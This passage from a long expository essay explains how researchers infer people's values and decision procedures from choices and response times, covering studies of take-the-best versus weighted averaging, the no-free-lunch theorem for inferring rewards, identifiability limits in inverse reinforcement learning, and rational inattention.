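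If a person who chose by one attribute under a deadline starts to trade attributes off once the deadline is removed, that is good evidence against a strict priority. If the person's choices stay the same, the cost of deliberation may still explain them, because a deadline is only one source of that cost. The person still has to find the information, keep it in mind and compare quantities of different kinds, and the experimenter hasn't made any of that easier.

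The pattern-sorting experiment itself contains signs of such a cost. Under the five-second deadline, people answered after about 2.3 seconds on average, less than half the time allowed, and got only 64% right when 80% was possible. A longer deadline would probably not have helped much. People may have struggled to spot four-symbol arrangements among the distractors or to remember what a missing feature meant, or they may have felt that a few more correct answers weren't worth the concentration.

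People can also feel time pressure without a deadline, because they could be doing something else. In the experiments in *When time is money*, people mostly adapted to this kind of pressure, but under it they earned less when their goal was to be accurate than when it was to save effort.

Removing an internal cost can change choices a great deal. *A new task format for investigating information search and organization* (Ettlin, Bröder and Henninger, 2014) describes a study in which Coupey let some participants take notes while they chose. Of those with scratch paper, 94% used a procedure that evaluates whole options, compared with 40% of those who had to rearrange the information in their heads. An experiment that varied only the deadline could have missed this difference.

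Lowering the cost of a comparison may also leave choices unchanged. Decider B makes the same 28 choices whether a comparison costs 0.4 or 0.1, so a researcher who cut the cost from 0.4 to 0.1 might wrongly conclude that B has strict priorities.

Changed choices are therefore stronger evidence against strict priorities than unchanged choices are for them. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a person has strict priorities or is avoiding effort, and that lifting the deadline would change the choices of 60% of people who are avoiding effort. If the person's choices change, the observer can rule out strict priorities, apart from mistakes. If they don't, the probability of strict priorities rises only from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.4), or about 71%. If people also had notes, a clear display and some practice, perhaps 95% of effort-avoiders would change their choices, and unchanged choices would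 raise the probability to about 95%. These calculations leave out steep weights, which would also keep the choices the same however easy the comparison became.

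## Choosing job candidates: what response times add

The deadline experiments limited how long people had to choose. Researchers can also record how long people take, and use the times to distinguish procedures that lead to much the same choices. Someone who looks at one attribute at a time, and never weighs anything, can make choices that look like they came from a weighted average, which is the reverse of the confusions discussed so far. Gal Atun, Vincent de Gardelle and Marius Usher studied this case in *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* (2026), and found that their participants' response times didn't fit the one-attribute-at-a-time procedure.

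### One attribute at a time, picked at random

Suppose an employer compares two job candidates, A and B, who have scores from 1 to 9 on three attributes with weights 3, 2 and 1. In the weighted average, these attributes count for 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. In the one-attribute procedure, the employer draws a single attribute at random, using those same fractions as probabilities, and picks whoever scores higher on it. Ties aside, the probability of picking A is

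P(A) = ½s₁ + ⅓s₂ + ⅙s₃,

where sᵢ is 1 if A is better on attribute i and 0 if B is. Over many choices, each attribute influences the outcome in proportion to its weight, although the employer never trades one attribute against another. Atun and colleagues simulated both procedures on 8,100 pairs of candidates and estimated the weights from the choices. The estimates were nearly the same for both.

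The one-attribute procedure is less accurate, if accuracy means picking the candidate with the higher weighted average. It did so 73% of the time with three attributes, 69% with four and 67% with five. One reason is that it ignores the size of a difference. If A is 8 points better on the first attribute and 1 point worse on the other two, A's weighted average is 3.5 points higher, but the employer still picks B half the time.

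A threshold D fixes this example. The employer now uses an attribute only if the candidates differ on it by more than D, and otherwise draws another. With D = 3, the two 1-point differences no longer count, so the employer always picks A. Accuracy with three attributes rises to 83%. At D = 5 it falls back to 78%, probably because the employer often has to use the last attribute drawn, which tends to be a minor one.

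Psychologists often classify people by whether their choices more often match take-the-best or the weighted average on pairs where the two disagree. When Atun and colleagues applied this test to simulated users of the threshold version, who never weigh attributes against each other, it wrongly favoured the weighted average in 85% of cases with three attributes.

The same thing could happen with strict priorities that change from day to day. A traveller might put time first on half the days, price first on a third and comfort first on the rest. This traveller refuses every trade-off on any one day, but a year of their choices could look like those of someone who balances all three. Adding a third train that is second best on everything would help tell the two apart, because the traveller would never take it, while someone who weighs the attributes often might. Atun and colleagues used only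 pairs, so their participants never had such a compromise option.

### Why the times should differ

Two pairs of candidates from the paper show how response times can help.

| | Pair 1: A | Pair 1: B | Pair 2: A | Pair 2: B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribute 1 (weight 3) | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Attribute 2 (weight 2) | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Attribute 3 (weight 1) | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Weighted average | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

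A leads by a third of a point in both pairs. But in pair 1 the differences on single attributes range from 6 points in A's favour to 6 in B's, a spread of 12, while in pair 2 the spread is only 4.

To predict response times from this, Atun and colleagues used a diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions. In the model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary for one option or the other, and stronger evidence reaches it sooner. For someone who takes the weighted average, the evidence is a third of a point in both pairs, so both should take equally long. Someone who uses one attribute sees a difference of at least 4 points in pair 1 and at most 2 points in pair 2, whichever attribute they draw, so pair 1 should be quicker. The threshold version makes the same prediction more strongly, because with D = 3 the first draw decides pair 1, while pair 2 takes all three draws.

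In the simulations with three attributes, the correlation between spread and response time was −0.18 for the one-attribute procedure and 0.01 for the weighted average. The first correlation is weak, and with 150 choices per person the sampling error is about 0.08, so the test works much better for a group than for an individual.

### The experiment

Fifty-four people in Paris each made 450 choices between job candidates. The candidates had three attributes in 150 of the choices, four in another 150 and five in the rest. The researchers prescribed the weight of each attribute. With three attributes, for example, intelligence counted three times as much as being easy to work with. People had three to five seconds per choice but typically took about 1.5, and they were right 84% of the time. After each choice, they rated their confidence and then learned whether they had been correct.

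| | 3 attributes | 4 attributes | 5 attributes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People classed as weighted-average users | 69% | 69% | 63% |
| Average share of choices siding with the weighted average when take-the-best disagreed | 62% | 57% | 56% |
| Weighted-average users too accurate for any one-attribute version | 16 of 37 | 9 of 37 | 13 of 34 |
| Correlation between spread and response time among the other weighted-average users | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

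Accuracy alone ruled out the one-attribute procedure for some people. For the others, it fitted choices about as well as the weighted average did, but their response times distinguished the two models. The correlations were close to zero, with standard errors of 0.02, and far from −0.18. Across all 54 people, choices were faster when one candidate had a larger lead in the weighted average.

Confidence fell as spread increased, which is also evidence against the one-attribute procedure. Someone who decides using a single attribute should feel surer when the difference on it is large, so their confidence should rise with spread. A plain weighted average doesn't predict the fall either, which suggests that people noticed when the attributes favored different candidates.

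This is good evidence that most of these people weren't picking attributes at random. The evidence that most of them weighed every attribute is weaker, because anyone who sided with the weighted average on more than half of the disputed pairs gets the same label, whether the share was 51% or 95%. In a replication with 63 people in another country, only 51% of participants were classified as weighted-average users with three attributes, and 40% with four. The correlation between spread and response time was again not negative.

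In a 2007 experiment by Bergert and Nosofsky, however, response times supported a probabilistic version of take-the-best. Participants learned from feedback which features made an insect poisonous. Atun and colleagues point out that take-the-best and the weighted sum always agreed during training, so people could have settled on one reliable feature without finding out that it could lead to wrong answers.

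### People who followed the most important attribute

About a third of the Paris participants counted as take-the-best users. Their median response times differed from the weighers' by less than a tenth of a second, which was not statistically significant. Saving time is therefore a poor explanation for their choices, though it may matter more when people have to recall the information, as in *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions*.

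The Paris participants who used take-the-best also didn't ignore the other attributes. When the weighted average favoured a different candidate from the one take-the-best picks, they took longer and felt less confident, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the difference on the first attribute. A strict reading of take-the-best doesn't predict this, because the procedure stops at the first attribute on which the candidates differ.

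Steep weights predict this effect, because the lesser attributes then shrink a candidate's lead without reversing it. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* proposes a model in which people raise the stated importance of each attribute to some power before using it to weight the scores and add them up. A power of 0 gives equal weights, 1 gives the stated weights, and a large power gives the same choices as take-the-best. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 and scores from 1 to 9, any power above about 5.2 matches take-the-best on every pair. The same project produced a rival theory, in which people switch between take-the-best and a weighted sum from one choice to the next.

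The slower responses don't prove that these people would have accepted a trade-off, though, because someone can notice what they are giving up and still refuse to let it affect their choice.

### Is weighing costly?

Explanations based on deliberation cost assume that combining attributes takes effort. Glöckner and Betsch (2008) challenged that assumption in *Multiple-Reason Decision Making Based on Automatic Processing*. They argued that people in Payne and colleagues' experiments had seemed to rely on shortcuts under time pressure because the software, Mouselab, hid information in boxes. Opening boxes one by one is slow, even for someone who can combine their contents quickly. In three experiments, Glöckner and Betsch compared Mouselab with open displays and then tried harder tasks. When people could see everything at once, they made choices in line with a weighted sum extremely quickly,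 in about 1.5 seconds by Atun and colleagues' account.

Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Modeling option and strategy choices with connectionist networks*, explain this speed with a network that has one node for each option and one for each attribute. An attribute's node excites the option it favours and inhibits the other, and more important attributes start with more input. The two options also inhibit each other. The nodes update together in rounds until their activation stops changing, and the more active option is the choice. The number of rounds predicts the response time, and the difference in activation between the two options predicts confidence.

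Unlike adding up attributes one by one, this model allows an extra attribute to speed up a decision if it supports the option already ahead. Glöckner and Betsch (2012), in *Decisions beyond boundaries*, found that people did sometimes decide faster with more information.

However, quick weighing has limits. Pachur (2022), in *Strategy selection in decisions from givens*, reviewed studies that openly displayed all the information and found that between 0% and 81% of participants used take-the-best or a similar shortcut. In Pachur's first experiment, 80 people judged which of two diamonds was more valuable, and the share using take-the-best was 12.5% with four attributes and 45% with eight. People who weighed eight attributes took more than three times as long as those who weighed four, and their typical error rate was 19%, compared with 8%.

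Use of take-the-best was much lower in a second experiment with 160 people, more training and regular breaks, at about 1% with four attributes and 10% with eight. Most people kept weighing, but slowly and with many mistakes. Layout also mattered in *Deliberation versus automaticity in decision making*, where people more often weighed automatically when the information was in a table than when it was spread over a map.

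A commuter who sees the times and fares of two trains side by side is therefore unlikely to need much effort to combine them. Deliberation cost is a more plausible explanation if the trains differ in many ways. But participants in these experiments were told how important or reliable each attribute was, whereas the commuter first has to work out how much ten minutes are worth. That could be the hardest part, and participants who quickly apply the weights they are given never have to do it.

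### What response times can identify

To infer a procedure from response times, researchers must assume how long each procedure takes, and their assumptions differ. Atun and colleagues treat faster choices between clearly different candidates as a sign of weighing. Pachur assumes that take-the-best takes longer the further down the list the first differing attribute is, while weighing takes equally long wherever that attribute is.

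Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, assume that the time needed to compute a weighted sum depends on the number of steps. All their choices involved two stocks and predictions from four experts, so a weighted sum should always have taken equally long. They therefore took faster answers to clear cases as evidence against step-by-step weighing and in favour of the network. In the other study, the same observation supports a weighted average, of which step-by-step weighing is one version. The two studies agree that people combined the attributes but differ on how they did so.

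Forst and Glöckner needed response times because every strategy they tested matched more than 80% of the choices on average. Using choices, response times and confidence, they assigned 59% of their 128 participants to the network model, 28% to a weighted sum and 13% to simpler rules. They also asked some people to decide intuitively and others to deliberate. Deliberating raised the average time from 5.6 to 9.2 seconds but didn't significantly change the mix of strategies, so a slow choice doesn't necessarily come from a different strategy.

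A fast choice may also just be an easy one. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) had 25 people choose between ways of dividing money with someone else. Selfish choices were about 0.3 seconds faster than generous ones, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for how strongly each person preferred one division. The faster times therefore do not by themselves show that selfishness is instinctive. In another experiment, changing the cost of generosity let them reproduce, remove or reverse an earlier finding that generous choices were faster. Similarly, a commuter who quickly picks the faster train may be following a habit, or may simply like that train much better.

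If larger differences in value do lead to faster choices, response times can tell us about values. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, work out what can be learned in this way. Let x be the value of option 1 minus the value of option 0, and G(x) the share of choices in which this difference is x or less. Choices alone identify only G(0), the share in which people pick option 0. Now suppose that a choice takes time c(|x|), where c falls as the difference grows. The share of choices that are for option 0 and take no longer than t is then

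G(−c⁻¹(t)).

An observer who knew c exactly could recover all of G, and one who knows only that c is decreasing can still establish some of G's properties. *Time will tell* (2018) uses the same assumption to recover preferences from noisy choices, and warns that wrongly assuming symmetry leads to false conclusions about those preferences.

The assumption can fail when a comparison is simple. Benkert and colleagues give Tversky's example of choosing between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar. People decide quickly, although the dollar hardly matters to them. Response times can also vary because people use different procedures to decide. To infer values from response times, an observer must therefore assume something about the procedure. Atun and colleagues had fixed the weights, so they could study the procedure itself.

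Anne, Bjørn and Cecilie from the travel example all take the faster trip every time. When it is 7.5 minutes faster, Cecilie values the saving at €1.25. If the slower trip is 50 cents cheaper, the faster one is still 75 cents better for her, but if the slower trip is €1 cheaper, the advantage shrinks to 25 cents and she should take longer to decide. Bjørn doesn't look at the prices, so they shouldn't affect how long he takes. They shouldn't affect Anne's response time either if she stops at travel time. Response times could therefore distinguish Cecilie from the other two, but not Anne from Bjørn. But the Paris take-the-best users suggest that Anne might notice the price and hesitate, which would make her response times look like Cecilie's.

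### A procedure isn't a set of values

Atun and colleagues' participants applied weights that someone else had chosen, so we can't infer from their response times what anyone wants in a job candidate. An employer who always hires the most intelligent candidate might be taking a shortcut or acting on a strict priority.

The method is also harder to apply to people's own preferences. The researchers could use accuracy to rule out the one-attribute procedure for some participants only because they knew which candidate was better. That knowledge also let them pick out the pairs on which take-the-best and the weighted average disagreed. For the employer's own choices, they would have to estimate the weights first, and the choices used to estimate them may come from a shortcut.

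One could instead ask the employer for the weights, but the answers may depend on when one asks. In an experiment that Glöckner and Betsch describe, people's ratings of how well various facts predict a city's size shifted after they thought about which of two cities was larger. In the network model, this happens because the links run both ways, so the leading option strengthens the attributes that support it. If the same is true of preferences, the weights people report after choosing are partly a result of the choice. The Norwegian travel surveys avoided this particular problem by asking about importance first.

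## The no-free-lunch theorem for rewards and planners

Researchers had to assume something about how people decide in order to infer values from response times. Computer scientists have to do the same in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. They usually assume that people choose the best available action, perhaps with random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can infer nothing about the reward without any such assumption, because every reward fits every pattern of behaviour. Lexicographic choices raise a narrower form of this problem that is harder to dismiss.

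### Every reward fits every policy

A policy π lists the action a person takes in every state, meaning every situation they could face. In the flats example, a state is the pair of flats on offer, an action is taking one of them, and the policy is the record of the 28 choices. A reward R gives each action in each state a number from −1 to 1. A planner p turns any reward into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with π, and is called a decomposition of π, if p(R) = π.

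Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy and how the world responds to each action. Such an observer can predict every choice, so they would learn nothing by watching for longer. Even so, for every policy π and every reward R there is a planner p with p(R) = π (Theorem 1). The proof takes p to be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. The policy therefore rules out no rewards, and it rules out only the planners that could never produce it.

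Probabilities don't get around this. The probability of seeing the policy if the person has reward R is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. The observer can't calculate it without first deciding how likely each planner is. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to the philosopher David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case never settle what ought to be.

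Three compatible pairs are especially easy to construct. Let R_π be the reward that gives 1 for the action in π and 0 for any other.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent: returns π for any reward | zero everywhere | wants nothing and follows π anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π | wants only to do what π prescribes |
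| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π | wants to avoid what π prescribes, and always fails |

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. A similar trick works on any decomposition, including a sensible one. Define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

so flipping the signs of both planner and reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. Decider C's record, for example, also fits someone who hates short walks to work, balconies and lifts, and who always takes the flat they like least.

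An assistant that knows this little about the reward can do a lot of harm. Let V(σ, R) be the expected total reward of the assistant's policy σ under R, and let V*(R) be the highest expected total reward of any policy. The regret is V*(R) − V(σ, R). Everitt and colleagues showed in 2017 that for any σ there is some reward under which the regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward. They were studying agents with a corrupted reward signal, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to inferred rewards.

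We can derive the bound by comparing a reward with its negative. Let D be the largest possible regret, and suppose policy ρ has that regret under reward R. The values of σ under R and −R cancel, so its two regrets add up to

V*(R) + V*(−R) ≥ V*(R) − V(ρ, R) = D,

because the best policy under −R does at least as well as ρ would. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be D/2 or more. In a single choice between two flats, tossing a coin achieves exactly this bound: the assistant can lose at most 1 on average, while picking the wrong flat can lose 2.

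### Why simplicity doesn't remove the problem

No-free-lunch theorems also exist for optimisation and other kinds of learning. Researchers usually get around them with a simplicity prior, which treats hypotheses with short descriptions as more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

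Applying the planner in the shortest compatible pair to its reward produces π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent planner, the extra code only has to ignore the reward and return π. If the extra code never takes more than k bits, every degenerate pair is at most k bits longer than the shortest compatible pair (Proposition 7). Flipping two signs also takes little code, so the lengths of (−p, −R) and (p, R) differ by at most k bits (Proposition 8).

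Both results require a programming language in which these operations are short. They would fail in a language designed so that the single character "0" stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. In ordinary languages, finding the action with the highest reward takes only a short loop, so the condition is plausible. However, there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

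Other measures of complexity don't help much either. Counting running time as well as length still favours the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity allows the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's allows the greedy pair. Requiring planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a pair that combines the indifferent pair in half the states with the greedy pair in the rest could still meet the requirement.

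Two pairs of nearly equal length can still differ a lot in probability. If each extra bit halves the probability, a pair that is 10 bits shorter is about 1,000 times as likely. The flipped pair isn't always the longer one, even though it seems to need two extra minus signs. Many engineers write programs that minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward. If an assistant mistakes that cost for the reward, it has the flipped pair, with no extra minus signs in the code.

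The degenerate pairs are a problem for a simplicity prior only if they are shorter than the pair we want the observer to find. Armstrong and Mindermann believe they are. Their Conjecture 9 is that the complexity of a reasonable pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is not close to the minimum. They argue for this but don't prove it, partly because a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably solve the original problem.

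They mainly argue that a reasonable pair contains a great deal of information about mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to specify the size of this effect for each person and product. Under the indifferent and greedy pairs, by contrast, the person never makes a mistake, and under the anti-greedy pair every choice is equally bad.

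Judgements about rationality also vary between cultures, and even within one person. When Slovic and Tversky (1974) tried to persuade participants that one answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, some changed their minds. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a reasonable pair of planner and reward involves choices that the policy doesn't settle. They add that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to decompose a policy into the two.

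These arguments make it plausible that a reasonable pair is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the alternatives. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that reproduces it might apply a realistic planner to a realistic reward. In that case the reasonable pair could be the shortest, and the degenerate pairs slightly longer because they would have to contain the same program. Nobody has shown whether this is true. Proposition 8 holds either way, so a simplicity prior might give the opposite reward a substantial probability even if the reasonable pair is the shortest.

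### Two sensible decompositions of one record

The 28 choices between flats have two nondegenerate decompositions. One combines an error-free planner, which always takes the flat with the higher utility, with Decider C's weights of 4, 2 and 1. These weights rank the eight flats in the same order as Decider A's strict priorities. The other combines a cost-limited planner, which stops comparing once a further comparison isn't worth its cost, with Decider B's weights of 4, 3 and 2. The table shows how many of the 28 choices each combination reproduces.

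| | Weights 4, 2, 1 | Weights 4, 3, 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error-free planner | 28 | 27 |
| Cost-limited planner, cost of 0.1 | 28 | 28 |

An observer who knew the person had the error-free planner could rule out weights of 4, 3 and 2, but both sets of weights would still fit if the observer knew the person had the cost-limited planner.

Despite Theorem 1, an observer can reasonably ignore the degenerate pairs, since everyone wants something and nobody reliably does the opposite of what they want. This doesn't resolve the tie between B and C, because economists routinely use the error-free planner, and the experiments in which people paid to uncover payoffs give some support to a cost-limited one.

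The tie also leaves much less ambiguity than the theorem does. Both decompositions imply that the person likes all three attributes and cares most about the walk to work. They disagree only about how to rank (1,0,0) and (0,1,1). If an assistant misreads B, B loses one unit on that pair, whereas B would lose nine if the assistant took the worst of the eight flats instead of the best.

A poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann shows that sensible planners can disagree about more than this. Alice has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. In either case she acts rationally on her estimate, but the two rewards are exact opposites.

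We could tell the two apart by reading the algorithm Alice uses, which estimates her chances either from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. That works only if we know what each part of the algorithm represents, which is much harder to find out for a brain than for a program with named variables. Recording which boxes people open on a screen has a milder version of this problem, because the record shows what they looked at but not why they ignored the rest.

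We can also count the effort of a comparison as part of the planner or part of the reward. If B dislikes phone calls, we can include that dislike in the reward and say that B plans perfectly. An assistant who makes the calls should still take (0,1,1), because B no longer has to make them. But suppose B wants to be the sort of person who doesn't fuss about balconies, and would be unhappy to have chosen a flat for that reason. B might make the same 28 choices, yet the assistant should take (1,0,0). We need a normative assumption to decide which of these counts as B's goal.

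### How a simplicity prior treats the tie

For these 28 choices, a simplicity prior tends to favour the error-free planner. Both decompositions need three weights, but the cost-limited one also needs a cost and a stopping rule. If these take 20 extra bits and each bit halves the probability, the prior favours the error-free decomposition by about a million to one. Both decompositions predict the same choices, so seeing the 28 pairs again would not change those odds. The observer would reach the same conclusion about B as about C, and would be wrong about B.

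The balance can change when the same cost explains behaviour in many settings. Suppose each comparison that isn't free costs B 0.3, and B chooses from three kinds of listing.

| What B can see for free | Error-free weights that fit B's choices |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 4, 2, 1 |
| Balconies and lifts, but not distance | 3, 4, 2 |
| Everything | 4, 3, 2 |

An observer who assumes the error-free planner has to conclude that B's wants change with the listing. The cost-limited planner fits all three records with one set of weights and one cost. If each set of weights takes 6 bits, the cost-limited reading takes 6 + 20 = 26 bits, however many listings there are. The error-free reading takes 6 bits for every listing that needs its own weights, so it is longer once there are five such listings. The cost-limited reading has a smaller advantage if the cost also has to change between listings.

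A simplicity prior can therefore help decide between B and C, given varied enough data. It still doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs, because the indifferent planner can contain the same short program and ignore the reward. The prior favors a short program for predicting B, but it doesn't establish which part of that program represents what B wants.

### What more data can do

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that watching a person in many environments doesn't remove the ambiguity about their reward when the planner is unknown. We can treat all the environments as one large environment whose states record which one the person is in. The person then has a single, longer policy, and Theorem 1 applies to it as before. More data can remove the familiar ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning if the person always acts optimally, because an observer can then rule out rewards that would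 have led to different choices.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) extends the point to the policies of every human being and everything people have written about what they want. An observer who treats a sentence such as "I wish I exercised more" as evidence must already assume that people sometimes report their wants truthfully. Without that assumption, the sentence is just more behaviour, which the indifferent planner reproduces like any other. Armstrong also rejects reading the theorem as a general claim that we can't know anything.

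More data does help if the observer allows only a limited class of planners. Suppose the observer assumes that B has the same weights in every setting and uses either the error-free planner or the cost-limited one. If B takes (0,1,1) over (1,0,0) when a listing shows everything, the observer can rule out weights of 4, 2 and 1. If B also takes (1,0,0) when comparisons require phone calls, the observer can rule out the error-free planner. Both conclusions depend on the assumption that B's weights stay the same.

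Even when the observer knows the planner exactly, choices may not identify the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the standard result for people who choose better actions more often but with some randomness, and who plan several steps ahead. If r is a reward that fits their behaviour, then for any function h of the state, so is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[h(s′)] − h(s),

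where s′ is the next state and γ, the discount factor, is the weight on rewards one step later. Suppose a traveller changes trains at Midway. We can add γh to the reward for boarding the train to Midway and subtract h from the reward for leaving Midway. After discounting, the two changes cancel, so no number of observed journeys would tell the observer whether the traveller enjoys arriving at Midway and dislikes leaving it.

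*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how many rewards a policy leaves undetermined. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 20 independent numbers because the probabilities of the three actions add up to 1 in each state. Researchers have to fix the other 10 by assumption, one for each state. They also usually assume that they know the discount factor and that people's beliefs about what will happen are accurate. If they treat the reward as known instead, they can use the choices to learn about those beliefs.

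How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the inferred reward is used for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which rewards remain possible under the three most widely used models of behaviour. One model assumes that people always act optimally, and the other two allow for randomness. If one of the random models is correct, every reward that fits the behaviour ranks all policies in the same order, so an assistant in the same environment can safely use any of these rewards. If people act optimally, the assistant can learn which policies are best but usually not how the others compare.

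These guarantees no longer hold in a new environment. If the train to Midway now runs straight through to the traveller's destination, the invented bonus for boarding remains but the penalty for leaving Midway no longer applies, so an assistant with the wrong reward will recommend that train too often. Skalse and Abate prove that, under all three models, every reward has an alternative that fits the old behaviour equally well but can differ greatly from the original reward once the discount factor or the way the world responds to actions changes, even slightly.

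Preferring simple rewards doesn't restore the guarantee. Skalse and Abate show that no rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the behaviour can be right in every case if some of those rewards would lead to the wrong result.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) found a similar limit for AI systems whose beliefs are unknown. In its example, a system chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each one affects patients and their blood pressure. Doctors then give some patients a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two sets of beliefs fit everything the system has done so far but favour different treatments for these patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, the system's preference for one treatment could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so observers can narrow the range but cannot rule out either choice. In other cases, the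 same method rules out some actions, which may be enough for safety if those are the dangerous ones.

### When the model of the planner is wrong

Limiting the class of planners makes inference possible, but the real planner may not be in that class. Skalse and Abate examined how wrong a model of the planner can be before it leads to the wrong reward. The assumption that people always act optimally tolerates no error. Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people take every action sometimes and choose better ones more often, tolerates more error. An observer using it can still identify the best actions correctly as long as people choose the best action more often than any other. If the observer also wants to rank all policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about how random people are.

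B doesn't meet even the weaker condition. On the disputed pair, (0,1,1) is better for B, but B takes (1,0,0) every time. An observer who models B as Boltzmann-rational will conclude that B prefers (1,0,0), and repeated choices will make the observer more confident. The model works for random mistakes because they tend to average out, but B skips the same comparison each time.

Errors about the environment can be worse. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor, or in the observer's model of how the world responds to actions, can produce a difference of about 0.5. This is the worst case, and typical differences may be much smaller. In experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), which Skalse and Abate cite, wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more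 accurate models led to smaller errors.

A correct model may also leave too much open. Many people discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward after t steps has weight 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying it is worth −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. With k = 1, the plan looks worthwhile at the start:

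−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.

Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0. So they buy the membership and then go home. An observer who assumes the person plans consistently would have to conclude that they like owning a gym membership.

Modelling the discounting correctly avoids that mistake, but Skalse and Abate prove that choices still don't generally contain enough information to find the best policy for such a person. An assistant also has to decide whether to serve the person's earlier wish to exercise or their current wish to go home. The same problem arises with someone who plans to compare fares every morning but never does.

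### Resource rationality and shared assumptions

One way to limit the planners is to use B's deliberation costs. If we assume that people use their limited time and computing power well, an apparent mistake may be a sensible way to save time or computation. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that resource rationality could in theory explain many biases this way and make some planners more plausible than others. But doing this in practice seems extremely difficult to them, and they think it assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

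The objection about evolution applies to theories in which a bias was the best use of limited computation in our ancestors' environment. It applies less to B, whose search is worthwhile given B's own weights, the effort of a phone call and the flats now on the market. But the observer still has to assume that B searches about as well as B can. Without that assumption, B might have skipped a call to save effort or because B forgot about balconies.

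People often agree about what others want and what mistakes they make, even though the theorem applies to people too. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. They hope that a small number of these would let an algorithm infer the rest from data. But agreement doesn't show that the shared assumptions are correct. For example, people could all conclude that B doesn't care about balconies because none of them has thought about the phone calls.

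In Armstrong's optimistic case, people label a few examples of preferences, beliefs and biases. The algorithm generalises from them well enough to read psychology papers and fiction as evidence about what people want, and learns the rest from there. In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate. Armstrong argues that some biases resemble tastes more than they resemble other biases. The algorithm would then go wrong as soon as it went beyond the labelled examples, and greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the categories aren't clearly separate.

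A label for lexicographic choices might be that B isn't necessarily indifferent to balconies just because B didn't ask about one. An algorithm could correctly extend this label to lifts, but it could also wrongly extend it to a parent who never asks what a less safe car would cost, and conclude that a big enough discount would change the parent's mind.

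## Recovering a utility and a cost of attention together

Labels for goals and mistakes have to come from people. Economists often assume instead that a person's wants and cost of attention stay the same from one decision problem to the next. If the observer can raise the stakes, someone who ignores balconies because they matter too little should behave differently from someone who ignores them because checking for them takes effort.

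The theory behind this is rational inattention, and the economist Christopher Sims set out an influential version in 2003. It assumes that people choose what to find out as well as what to do. The state is whatever matters to the choice but isn't yet known, such as what two flats offer. The person picks an attention strategy, which determines what they are likely to notice in each state. They then update their beliefs and take the action with the highest expected utility. The best attention strategy maximises expected utility minus the cost of attention. In the simple case of Decider B, the strategy specifies which attributes to ask landlords about and when to stop.

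Caplin (2016) points out in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that ordinary records of choices mix up what people want with what they notice. Tests of rational inattention therefore use richer data that show how often a person takes each action in each state. The observer must know what both flats were really like, but doesn't need to know which phone calls B made.

### Two conditions on choices

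*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) gives two conditions that such data satisfy if and only if some cost of attention makes the person's behaviour optimal. Let Pᵢ(a, ω) be the probability that, in problem i, the state is ω and the person takes action a, and let uᵢ(a, ω) be the utility of that action in that state.

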